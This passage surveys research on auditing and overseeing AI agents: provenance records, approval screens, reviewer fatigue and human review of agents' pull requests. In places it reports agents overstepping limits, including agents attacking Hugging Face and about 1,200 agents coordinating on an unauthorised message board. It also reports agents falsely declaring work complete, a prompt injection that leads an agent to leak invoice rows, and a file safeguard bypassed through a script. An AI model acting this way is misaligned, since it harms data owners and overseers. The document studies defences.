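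But the lineage graph records only what has already happened. If another team has just approved a component that will read the folder at the end of the quarter, the auditor can learn of it only from a declared dependency. A company therefore needs lineage records to trace past harm and declared dependencies to see who is about to be affected.

The finance team approved A v1 for saving totals, and the support team approved B v1 for posting them. Nobody approved A v2 or the transfer of account rows to a supplier. An auditor can establish this only if each approval includes a hash and a purpose. Surapani and colleagues found few deployments that could reliably trace actions to a person and keep those actions within what that person had delegated.

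Xia and colleagues also tested how Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, records approvals. Hermes has a setting that holds changes to skills until someone approves them. The setting worked, since a pending change left the current skill alone and an approved change took effect only if its format was valid. But Hermes's log stored hashes of the skill before and after the change without linking them to the proposal or the decision, so the researchers had to link them with their own test program.

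The approver's preview also failed for complete rewrites of a skill, and it failed in the same way whether the new text was valid or malformed. Approving valid text still applied it, so a person could have approved a rewrite without being able to read it, and the log would look the same as if they had reviewed it carefully. An approval record should therefore include what the approver saw.

### What the designs record and how researchers tested them

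*AGENTTRAILS* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds lineage from ordinary logs after the fact. *Correct Is Not Governed* (Salas, 2026) presents MATRIX, which records the grounds for each piece of work and what would make it out of date.

| Design | What it records | Exact version of a component | Human approval | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROV-AGENT | Tool calls, prompts, responses and the data passed between steps | Possible, but not in the software described | No dedicated record described | Example queries on an imitation of a 3D-printing workflow |
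| Runtime skill bill of materials | Skills offered, selected, active or excluded in one run | Yes | Relevant permission decisions | A proposal that nobody has tested as a whole |
| SkillFortify | Installed skills with their hashes, capabilities, dependencies and known flaws | Yes | None described | 540 generated skills, mainly to see whether it detects malicious ones |
| AgentTrails | Steps and data flows that it infers from logs | Only if the log has it | Only if the log has it | Two worked examples |
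| MATRIX | Policies, facts, decisions, tasks, evidence and verdicts | Versions of policies and facts | Delegations and verdicts on tasks | Small invented cases and a failed transfer test |

None of these tests measured whether people investigating an incident found the cause more often with the record than without it. The evidence that provenance records help auditors therefore mostly shows that software can store the right facts.

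Souza and colleagues demonstrated PROV-AGENT on a planned workflow for printing metal parts at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. Sensors report on each printed layer, a physics model predicts the effect of possible settings, and an agent running on GPT-4o chooses one. Each choice feeds into the next, so one mistake can affect every later layer. The researchers gave five example queries, including ones for tracing a surprising choice back to its prompt and following an error forward to the results it affected. They did not check whether the answers were complete or measure how much the recording slowed the work.

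AgentTrails suits a company that has logs but never set up provenance records. It draws an exact link when a later tool call names something that an earlier call produced, such as a file path, a web address or a storage ID. If two calls merely share a value or a term, it infers a candidate link. A language model can then propose corrections, but the software accepts them only if they refer to items in the graph and respect the order of events. The auditor can still see which links are exact, which are inferred and which the model has revised. This matters because an exact link could settle who used a file, whereas an inferred one should only lead the auditor to investigate further.

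Wu and colleagues labelled 234 links by hand in ten logs to measure accuracy against, but so far they report only that preliminary results are promising. Each graph covers a single log. When AgentTrails combines several logs, it lines up similar steps to compare them and doesn't follow a file from one agent's run into another's. Someone investigating A and B would have to match file names across the two agents' logs. This would probably work unless every new invoice file overwrites the last one under the same name, in which case the logs would also need a hash of each file.

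SkillFortify has the largest test, but it measures how well the tool detects malicious skills rather than what an auditor can reconstruct. The tool detected 250 of 270 malicious skills and raised no false alarms on 270 harmless ones. Bhardwaj generated the harmless skills to contain nothing suspicious, and acknowledges that skills from real installations would be a harder test. The tool missed all eight cases of dependency confusion, where an attacker's component replaces the one the user meant to install, because detecting them requires information from outside the skill. After such an attack, a bill of materials can accurately list the installed component even though the user meant to install a different one.

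### Recording why the work was allowed

In MATRIX, language models read documents, propose decisions and do the work, while rule-based software keeps the record. The record has six parts: policies and delegated powers, accepted facts, decisions, tasks, receipts (evidence that a task is complete) and verdicts on whether that evidence is good enough. Each decision, task, receipt and verdict links to the versions of whatever it relied on. The software only adds to the record, so a failed attempt stays there after a successful retry.

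Salas argues that a correct result does not show that the work was properly authorised. In one experiment, a small model, Phi-4, handled five invented cases three times each, using 13 policies and other documents. With an ordinary search of the documents, it chose the right action all 15 times, so an auditor who checked only the actions would have found nothing wrong. But in six runs it cited documents that did not govern the case. For a decision on biometric data, for example, it cited a research note with no authority.

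With MATRIX, the model again chose correctly all 15 times. It cited no irrelevant documents when it flagged which cases needed a policy check. But when every case had to be checked, it accepted an irrelevant exception in two runs, and MATRIX recorded the exception as a valid ground, so the record can contain the model's errors. The MATRIX versions used 20% and 37% more model calls than the ordinary search, so some of the improvement may come from the extra checking.

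Another experiment examined agents' claims to have finished their work. The job was to approve a new supplier, which involved six tasks, and the evidence for one of them, a data processing agreement, was missing. Without MATRIX, the agent declared the job complete in all three runs, even after reviewing its own plan. MATRIX refused to close the job each time and named the missing evidence. In a second version, the agent could try again, and MATRIX closed the job only after checking the new evidence.

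This kind of record would be useful at a company where agents review most of the work. A claim that "tests passed" would have to point to a test result that someone can open. But somebody must first define what counts as evidence. For A, the revised version would have met a definition that required only that the totals match the ledger.

### Redoing only the affected work

MATRIX can also use its links to limit how much work must be redone after a change. Salas calls this selective invalidation. When a new version of a policy or fact replaces an old one, the software follows the recorded links to every decision, task, receipt and verdict that relied on the old version. It marks them stale and issues replacement tasks. Everything else remains valid, along with its evidence.

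Salas tested this with the six supplier tasks. After the agent had completed them, a new privacy policy changed the evidence required for the data processing agreement. MATRIX reissued that one task and kept the receipts for the other five. The comparison system had no record of dependencies, so it repeated all six tasks. Over three runs, MATRIX redid 3 tasks and the comparison system redid 18. The final work from both systems complied with the new policy.

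The sixfold saving follows from the test's design, in which one of six tasks had changed. If all six had relied on the changed part of the policy, the saving would have been zero. The test also supplied the change and its dependencies, so MATRIX did not have to find either.

In the invented company, a system like this could mark as stale the invoice file, the post and any cash forecast made from the file. The support team would not have to recheck unrelated work, which would save reviewers' time, often scarcer than the agents'. However, a missing link would leave a bad file marked as valid, and nobody would get a warning. Salas accepts that repeating everything is safer when there is no reliable lineage.

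### A rule that blocked every complete file

A company that depends on its records may want to block work whenever the record is incomplete. MATRIX can enforce such a rule without relying on the model's judgment. In Salas's 12 runs where a required type of policy was missing, the model never proposed asking a person, but MATRIX stopped it and escalated every time. In 120 runs with complete documents, MATRIX never stopped the work unnecessarily. However, Salas wrote both the rule and the cases, and added the cases with complete documents after seeing the first result.

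A transfer test then checked whether the rule worked on documents from elsewhere. Separate agent sessions prepared 30 packets of documents. Other sessions, which had not seen the rule, judged whether each packet was complete and agreed with one another on 26 of the 30. In the final judgment, 23 packets were incomplete and 7 were complete. MATRIX blocked all 30, so it was right 77% of the time, the same as a system that blocks every packet without reading it.

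Salas then tried to fix the comparison by allowing for differences in wording. On an enlarged set of 40 packets, MATRIX blocked all 20 incomplete ones but admitted only 3 of the 20 complete ones. Salas does not count this as a new test, because the original packets had already been used to diagnose the problem.

The packets were invented and models judged them, so the verdicts could be wrong. But the reviewers disagreed on only four packets, and those disagreements can't account for all seven complete packets that MATRIX blocked. More likely, the rule blocked them because it reflected how one person organises documents. A finance team could make the same mistake if it required every component to cite an invoice-approval number, which the support team's components would never have. Before such a rule stops any work, a company could test it on other teams' past records and count how many good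 ones it would have blocked.

Software that applies fixed rules can also have faults. In a later check of a separate part of MATRIX, two of three deceptive runs were closed as complete because the model's revised answer had skipped the final check. Salas has since fixed this fault.

### What a signature proves

A digital signature shows who published a component and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the component is safe. The finance team's agent could have signed the revised A with the company's own key, and the signature would have been valid on the day the rows went out.

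SkillFortify treats signatures as one of several reasons to trust a skill. Bhardwaj adapted the idea of graded levels from Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), a framework that grades software by how well its origin and build process are protected. SkillFortify rates a skill from 0 to 1 on four measures and takes a weighted sum: 30% for provenance, 30% for the result of a code analysis, 20% for community use and 20% for security history. It then multiplies the total by the lowest score among the skill's dependencies, so a well-made skill scores low if it relies on a poor one.

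| Final score | Level |
|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | L0, unsigned |
| 0.25 to below 0.50 | L1, signed |
| 0.50 to below 0.75 | L2, community verified |
| 0.75 and above | L3, formally verified |

These names can be misleading, because the level depends only on the total. A new, unsigned skill by an anonymous author, with no users and no dependencies, scores 0.5 and counts as "community verified" if the analysis finds nothing and the skill has no past incidents. A popular, signed skill with a clean history and a critical violation in its code can score 0.7, which puts it at the same level. SkillFortify reports the violation separately, but a company that looked only at the level would miss it. Setting a minimum for each of the four points would be safer.

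The score also halves about every 69 days without an update, which makes sense for software that needs regular security fixes. For agent-made components, this could favor the wrong version. If nobody had touched the approved A for six months, it would have lost about five-sixths of its score, and the revision that exposed the account rows would have restarted the count of days. The current version of SkillFortify does not yet create signatures, so companies would have to get them elsewhere.

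### Gaps in the record and too much to read

Lineage covers only the channels that the software records. Xia and colleagues found a similar gap in a safeguard in Deep Agents, an agent system from the software company LangChain. Their rule to protect a file stopped the agent's file tools from changing it, but a script that the agent ran from the command line still could. If a company recorded only calls to the file tools, the script's change would be missing from the lineage. A colleague who copies a table into a chat message would also leave a gap. Xia and colleagues warn that "incomplete records can create false assurance", and an auditor who sees an unbroken line from A to one file may well assume that no other file came from A.

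A complete record can be too long for an auditor to read in full. In the printing workflow, a part can have thousands of layers, and each decision depends on the one before, so under the cautious rule the last decision inherits the ancestry of all the earlier ones. An auditor can ask for a summary, but it may omit the link that matters. In one of Salas's stress tests, a model had to recover the effects of two corrections from a history of about 25,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. It succeeded in 8 of 120 attempts when given summaries written by models, and in all 120 when given the results of a structured query on the MATRIX record. Summaries did better in another test, where they kept the facts needed, but a query is probably the better starting point if the auditor knows which file or component to ask about.

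Investigators faced both problems after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of the research nonprofit and a contractor, examined how the agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there and shared tools, according to Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*. A provenance system that covered only authorised channels would have missed those exchanges. To go through the data, the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. Manual analysis was "completely infeasible" in the time available, according to their report, as quoted in Mother Jones' *We're now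 relying on AI to police AI* (2026). The investigators noticed no case of the model lying about what it found, but were not confident that they would have detected one.

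## Experiments on what human reviewers catch

A person at an approval gate, like an auditor, often has too much to read, but has less time to read it because an agent's work is waiting and more requests keep arriving. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) treats the reviewer's attention as a limited budget. Every request, dangerous or not, uses some of it, so a company that asks for approval of everything may leave its reviewers with little attention for the dangerous requests.

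### How more review can lower safety

In Turan's model, a program called the guard assigns a risk score from 0 to 100 to each action that an agent proposes. Actions that score below a threshold run automatically. The guard escalates the rest, meaning it holds them until a person approves or refuses them. A dangerous action can get through because the guard scored it too low or because a tired reviewer approved it. Lowering the threshold makes the first mistake rarer and the second more common.

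The reviewer's reliability, r, depends on how many requests the person has handled so far (ℓ) and how many they can handle before fatigue sets in (C):

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

The reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first C requests. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each request until it reaches 20%, where it stays. If C is 25, the reviewer has a 60% chance of catching a dangerous action at the 45th request and a 20% chance from the 65th onwards.

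Turan applied the model to 125 actions by coding agents, most of them hard to judge, such as installing a software package or running a disguised deletion command. The guard was poor at telling safe actions from dangerous ones, and Turan weights a missed catastrophe 50 times as heavily as a needless question. Escalating almost everything therefore gave the lowest penalty with a perfect reviewer, but it is no longer the safest policy when the reviewer tires.

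| Requests before fatigue sets in | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything is worse in every row, but the reviewer's capacity matters more than the threshold. A reviewer with a capacity of 50 who sees every action lets through 39% of the dangerous ones, slightly fewer than a reviewer with a capacity of 25 and the best threshold. On these figures, a company with an overloaded reviewer would gain more by adding a second person than by tuning the guard.

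An attacker could also exploit the reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. In another of Turan's simulations, there are 50 harmless actions. If the guard escalates 88% of them, the reviewer has handled 44 requests when the malicious one arrives, and approves it about 40% of the time. If the guard escalates only 26%, the reviewer has handled 13 and catches it. An agent that asks permission for every routine step could produce as many requests without any attacker.

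All of this comes from a formula. Turan assumed the shape of its fatigue curve, has not fitted it to anyone's behaviour, and acknowledges that the result follows directly from that shape. The formula also has no term for rest, so breaks do not reduce the modelled reviewer's fatigue.

Real workers don't always show such a decline. *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) studied nurses who rate the urgency of callers' problems for a Swedish telephone service. The researchers predicted in advance that tired nurses would fall back on their own most common rating and give higher ratings overall. They compared nurses on overlapping morning and afternoon shifts, and calls before and after breaks. In every main test, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue made no difference as if it had the predicted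 effect. The study measured shifts in ratings, not missed emergencies, and it doesn't rule out weaker effects. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that reviewers generally lose two points per request.

Reviewers may also disagree about which actions are dangerous. Turan had a language model play three reviewers (one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance), who labelled each of the 125 actions as safe, needing approval or to be blocked. Their agreement was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, which extends the kappa measure described earlier to more than two reviewers:

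κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0.52, which Turan calls moderate, would mean actual agreement of about 71% if, for example, chance alone would produce 40% agreement. The pragmatic persona labelled 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45, so they differed mainly in how much risk they would accept. People might agree more or less than these personas did. But a reviewer's catch rate means little until someone has defined what the reviewer should catch, and in experiments with people, a written instruction or an assigned task usually defines it.

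### Oversight saturation

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, use the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents act faster and in greater numbers than people can review. Their report, which Australia's industry department funded, analyses risks and contains no experiment. It says that reviewers get tired, and that they also come to trust automated output and stop forming their own view of the task. Over time, they may lose the skills they would need to judge that output.

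Saturation can be well advanced before anything goes wrong, because a reviewer who approves everything gets the same results as a careful one as long as every request is harmless. Reid and colleagues therefore suggest that companies set a maximum load for each reviewer and track signs of strain, such as the time spent on each request and the share that reviewers overrule. If the load exceeds the limit, the company should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Fixed rules could handle low-risk actions that are easy to reverse.

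The report also recommends mixing known bad requests in with the ones reviewers normally see and counting how many they catch. This is probably its most useful suggestion, because none of the company accounts includes such a count. The report gives no figures on how well any of these measures work.

### Four ways to show a request

An attentive reviewer can still approve the wrong thing if the screen doesn't show what is wrong with it. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, using cases much like the accident with A and B. In one, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an external auditor only the totals. Text that an attacker has planted in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name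 are all acceptable, and the request breaks the user's instruction only because of what went into the file several steps earlier.

Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. They distinguish it from a local violation, which is visible in the request itself, for example because the recipient is prohibited.

The Cumulative Consent Ledger is an approval screen designed to make cumulative violations easier to see. It shows the user's instruction word for word, the exact action awaiting approval, the history of the file, and a short statement of their combined effect. In the invoice case, the reviewer reads that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the action would send it to the auditor. The reviewer can open the recorded events behind this statement. The ledger doesn't label the action a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the effect with the instruction.

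The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four displays. After two practice rounds, each volunteer approved or refused 12 requests, six of them unsafe, in a session of about 20 minutes. This produced 960 decisions in total, with 120 on unsafe requests and 120 on legitimate ones for each display.

| Display | What the reviewer sees | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
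|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | A short description of the action | 66 (55.0%) | 110 (91.7%) | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | Also the precise details of the tool call | 52 (43.3%) | 108 (90.0%) | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Chronological log | Also the user's instruction and all earlier events in time order | 39 (32.5%) | 105 (87.5%) | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | The same facts as the log, arranged around the consequence | 29 (24.2%) | 103 (85.8%) | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

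Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Showing them the full log reduced unsafe approvals by 22.5 percentage points compared with the ordinary prompt. This is unsurprising, because someone who sees only a short description can't know where a file came from, however carefully they read it.

The log and the ledger contain the same facts, so any difference in results should come from how the facts are arranged. Volunteers approved ten fewer unsafe requests with the ledger. Adjusting for task type, task length, request order, and differences between people and scenarios gave an estimate of 7.9 points fewer, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more. The ledger probably helps, but it may make no difference. Hossain and colleagues did not preregister their analysis and don't say whether they assigned people to displays at random.

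The ledger's advantage in speed is slightly better supported. Reviewers took about five seconds less per decision with the ledger than with the log, and the interval for that difference just excludes zero. But they took at least twice as long with either one as with the ordinary prompt, and found both much more demanding.

When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the ledger and 7 of 30 with the log. That is no worse than the ledger's average, so these cases may not have been unusually hard. Hossain and colleagues suspect that a single statement is too compressed to explain a consequence that passes through several files. They suggest a small lineage diagram or a step-by-step derivation instead, but have not tested either. A company whose components contain other components would particularly need help with such cases.

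A clearer display can also leave people more confident when they are wrong. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had 12 people check a web-browsing agent's answers. With a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, people found errors faster, but their accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. In the team's studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by saying that the agent's process was reasonable.

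Hossain and colleagues found that volunteers' confidence matched their accuracy better with the ledger than with the log. But they assumed that every consequence statement the volunteers saw was correct, and they still need to test whether people would notice a false or incomplete one.

### The monitor behind the ledger

In a company, software would have to work out the consequence before anyone could read about it. Hossain and colleagues tested their software for this, the monitor, in a separate test without reviewers. The monitor records what the agent actually does and tracks lineage by the cautious rule described earlier. It then compares the waiting action with the user's instruction and labels it "allowed", "violation" or, if the record is incomplete, "unknown".

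The monitor flagged 107 of 120 unsafe requests (89.2%), returned "unknown" for six and let seven pass. On 120 legitimate requests, it raised five false alarms and returned "unknown" twice. It too did worse on cumulative violations, detecting 86% of them compared with 95% of local ones.

In another test, the monitor blocked every action that it flagged or couldn't judge. Without the block, one agent carried out an unauthorised action in 52 of 120 runs that contained an attack, and a second agent did so in 58. With the block, those counts fell to 6 and 7, and each agent completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs. The block worked without relying on the agent's own judgment, but both agents used small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, so the results don't show how often a current leading model would follow the planted text.

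The monitor needs both the lineage links and the user's instruction. Without the links, it detected only 60% of cumulative violations. Without the instruction, it detected 37.5%, and false alarms rose from 5 to 15 out of 120. At the invented company, nobody had written down that B should post only totals, so a monitor would have had no basis for raising an alarm.

Missing records also made the monitor less effective. It detected 64% of cumulative violations when it received only part of the record, and blocking the unknown cases reduced the share of harmless runs that one agent completed from 83% to 77%. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending unknown cases to a person, with a note of what evidence is missing.

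### A thousand requests

Half of the requests in the volunteers' sessions were unsafe, whereas nearly all requests in a company would be legitimate. Suppose a company's agents make 1,000 requests, 10 of them unsafe, and its reviewers perform as the volunteers did.

| Display | Unsafe requests approved, out of 10 | Legitimate requests refused, out of 990 | Hours of review at the median time |
|---|---|---|---|
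| Ordinary prompt | 5.5 | 82 | 4.5 |
| Exact action | 4.3 | 99 | 6.5 |
| Chronological log | 3.3 | 124 | 10.7 |
| Ledger | 2.4 | 140 | 9.2 |

With the ledger instead of the ordinary prompt, reviewers would stop about three more unsafe requests, but they would also refuse nearly 60 more legitimate ones and spend twice as long on review. The change may be worthwhile if the requests involve customers' account rows, but may not be if the worst outcome is a wrong entry in an internal calendar. With any of the displays, only about one in 20 refused requests would be unsafe, so colleagues and reviewers might soon come to regard refusals as mistakes.

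If the monitor blocked both violations and unknown cases at the rates in its own test, it would let through about 0.6 of the 10 unsafe requests and stop about 58 legitimate ones. Both results are better than those for any of the displays. If it sent only the unknown cases to a person, that person would see about 17 requests instead of 1,000. But in that test the monitor had complete records and clear instructions, and few companies could supply both for every component.

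The volunteers' rates may not carry over either, because people tend to miss more when the thing they are looking for is rare, which is known as the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in medical images. When 10% of the images showed such a cell, individual students missed 51.1% of those images on average. They missed a smaller share when such images were more common, but raised more false alarms. If approvals work the same way, reviewers in the example would refuse fewer than 140 legitimate requests with the ledger but approve more than 2.4 unsafe ones. The size of the change is unknown, because a request is very different from a picture of a cell.

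Adding more reviewers might not solve this. When most students missed a rare cell, a majority vote among seven of them did worse than one student. A company that asks several colleagues to approve a request should probably let any one of them stop it.

Feedback may help more. Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment with 290 people on a platform for labelling medical images. Cancerous cells made up 20% of everyone's unlabelled images, but either 20% or 50% of the images on which people received feedback. The people in the 50% group missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms. The known bad requests that Reid and colleagues recommend might therefore keep reviewers alert as well as test them, if the reviewers learn afterwards which ones they missed. This remains to be tested, because the experiment did not involve approving agents' actions.

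### Rules that people write in advance

If people approve too much when an agent is waiting, it might help to have them decide beforehand what it may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people in the United States who worked outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven were part of what the user had asked for, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages without being asked to.

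People in the first group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a language model allowed eight actions automatically and passed the other ten to the participants for a decision, including all seven cases of overreach. People in the third group first set four rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

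| | Separate approval of every action | Automated review first | Rules written in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time on decisions, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After adjustment, the group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved every action separately (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with automated review, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

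This main sample is not fully randomised, because Yan first assigned people at random, then recruited more only for the rules group to bring it closer to the others in size. In the initial sample of 94, the rules group had only 16 people, but it already trailed the other two by 25 and 19 points. The later recruitment therefore doesn't seem to explain the result.

The rules protected people so little because participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which left each decision to the user. The 35 people in the group faced 245 overreach actions in total. "Never" rules blocked 31 of these and "allow" rules let 15 run. The remaining 199 fell under "ask" rules, and participants approved 133 of them and refused 66. If they had refused as often as the people who decided every action separately, the group would have blocked about 61% of the overreach actions, slightly more than either of the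 other groups.

It is less clear why they approved so much when asked. People who had chosen "never" received no prompts in that category, so the people who were prompted may have been more willing to approve from the start. This can't fully explain the result, because the 39.6% already includes everything that the "never" rules blocked. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel that they had dealt with the risk, but the study did not collect their reasons. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control.

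"Ask" was often a sensible choice. For example, a "never" rule for deletion would also have stopped the assistant from deleting a duplicate file that the user wanted removed. In the private-information category, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". A "never" rule there would have blocked two cases of overreach and nothing useful, but participants could not have known that when they wrote the rule.

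An action can also overreach without doing harm. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many users might welcome, and 88% of the people who decided every action separately approved it. But when prompts appeared, the group with rules had the highest approval rate for all seven actions. Its approval rate for reading private messages was 74%, compared with 35% in the group that decided every action separately.

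The study gives little support to the idea that fewer prompts make people more careful. The automated reviewer cut the prompts from 18 to 10 and kept all those that involved overreach, yet people who saw the 10 blocked slightly less overreach than people who saw all 18. This doesn't refute Turan's model, because 18 quick decisions would hardly exhaust anyone.

A company would probably do better with narrower rules that decide a case without asking a person, such as the rule described earlier against sending out anything derived from customer accounts. A rule to ask before each of B's posts would only have given the support team one more familiar prompt. Yan suggests basing rules on the recipient, amount, purpose or type of data, and showing users in advance how often an "ask" rule would interrupt them, but did not test either idea. The software also has to recognise what a rule covers. When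 Yan tested a language model that sorts tools into categories, a simulated "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked.

### Reviewers who do this all day

The people in these two experiments worked for 10 to 20 minutes, and their mistakes harmed nobody. Employees might do better because they know what each supplier is supposed to receive, can ask a colleague, and may be held responsible for a leak. They might also do worse, because unsafe requests are rarer at work and the prompts soon look alike. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describe clicking through familiar prompts.

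The differences between displays are more likely to hold outside the experiment than the rates themselves. Even an experienced reviewer can't see a file's origin in a prompt that leaves it out, so the log's advantage over the ordinary prompt should hold in most workplaces. The ledger's smaller advantage over the log is harder to predict. Reading 12 steps of a log would become tedious by the hundredth request, which favours the ledger, but reviewers might also stop reading the ledger's short statements once they became familiar.

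Some of the best evidence on people who look for rare problems all day comes from medicine. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, followed 360 experts who examined mammograms from over a million women in England. Screening found cancer in 0.82% of the women, close to the rate of unsafe requests in the example above. The experts' detection rate did not fall as they examined up to 200 women's mammograms without a substantial break, and they became faster and raised fewer false alarms. The share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%.

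So people can look for something rare for long hours without becoming less accurate. But these reviewers were qualified specialists who set their own pace and chose their own breaks, and two of them examined each woman's mammograms independently. At an approval gate, the agents usually set the pace, and the reviewer may have had no training in what to look for.

A company could test its own reviewers by adding requests it knows are unsafe to their normal work, both early and late in the day. It would need to keep these test requests rare so that the reviewers don't become unusually alert. To distinguish a 75% catch rate from a 50% one, it would need roughly 60 test requests at each time of day. If one request in every hundred were a test, the reviewers would have to go through about 12,000 requests in all. A large company's agents might produce that many in weeks, but a small team would need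 much longer to collect them.

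## How people review agents' work in practice

Companies rarely publish what their reviewers do, but open-source projects do much of their reviewing in public. When an agent opens a pull request on GitHub, the comments and approvals stay on the page, so researchers can count how often a person took part in the review.

### Who reviews agents' pull requests

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by coding agents in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, which users give to projects they like or want to follow.

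| Recorded review | Pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,621 | 61.4% |
| Agents only | 7,625 | 22.7% |
| People and agents | 4,034 | 12.0% |
| People only | 1,316 | 3.9% |

In 28,246 cases, or 84%, no person left a recorded review, and the other 5,350 show some human part. (The paper's text puts mixed reviews at 40.34% of all reviewed pull requests, but its own counts give 31%.)

The 84% of changes classed as unreviewed may include some that a maintainer read carefully and merged without comment. Duma and colleagues could not distinguish these from changes that nobody read, and they warn against treating their figures as proof that human oversight has declined.

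The overall rate also depends on which projects are counted. In the repositories that had human-written pull requests for comparison, people took a recorded part in 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the human ones. Subtracting these repositories from the total leaves about 24,000 agent-written pull requests, and people took a recorded part in only about 10% of them. The low overall rate therefore seems to come largely from how certain projects work, and less from people ignoring a change because an agent wrote it. Perhaps many of the remaining projects have one or two maintainers who see no point in commenting on their own agent's work, but the study did not look into this.

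In repositories with both human-written and agent-written pull requests, the two kinds differed more in how people took part in review than in how often they were reviewed. Among reviewed pull requests, people reviewed 25% of the human-written ones without agent reviewers, compared with 8% of the agent-written ones. About a quarter of people's comments on agent-written pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% of their comments on human-written ones.

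The researchers put most other human comments into one category, which includes both detailed criticism and "lgtm" (looks good to me). They tried to separate the two but could not do so consistently. Some of the 5,350 pull requests with human involvement may therefore contain no human judgment of the code, only a command or thanks.

### What a rise in merged changes can show

Agents seem to help people get more changes merged. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites a field study at Microsoft in which developers who adopted coding agents had a lasting increase in merged pull requests. It also cites a comparison in which pull requests that people wrote with AI were merged faster, and with fewer recorded comments and reviews, than those written without it.

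One reading is that review kept up with the extra changes, and that reviewers commented less because there were fewer problems. Agents can correct formatting and run tests before a person looks at a change, which leaves less to discuss, and many of the extra changes may be routine.

The other reading is that these measures miss what review lost. Somebody can merge a change without understanding it. The rate of reverts, where somebody undoes a merged change, would be better evidence, but it counts only faults that people notice and trace to the right change. The revised component A could have been merged within minutes and never reverted, because its totals were still correct. Review also spreads knowledge of the code among colleagues, which neither merges nor reverts measure.

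Neither reading fits all the evidence. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. So the people who do review agents' work seem to put in more effort, while many changes receive no visible human attention. An average over all merged changes would hide this split. To choose between the readings, a company would need somebody to re-examine a sample of merged changes without time pressure.

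### How developers divide the work of oversight

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents at work. Twelve were the researchers' colleagues at Microsoft, on separate teams. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, so the tools discussed are more than a year old.

The developers described four kinds of oversight. Before giving an agent a task, they set limits, such as a list of things it must never delete. They planned the work with the agent and split it into small pieces. They could watch the agent as it worked, and they reviewed the result.

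The developers rarely watched the agents work. The researchers suspect this was because the tasks were small, so an agent finished quickly and the developer could check its output instead. Checking the output afterwards may be sensible for a single short task, but the study can't show whether it would work for agents that run for hours.

How carefully developers reviewed an agent's code depended on how they expected it to be used. One developer read and approved every line of code for a larger system because his colleagues made decisions that relied on him knowing exactly how it worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on prototypes that only had to work in a demonstration. Both choices are reasonable when the developer knows how the code will be used. But if agents share a library, one agent can save a script from a prototype, and others may then use it in important work even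 though it has had only the light review that suited a demonstration.

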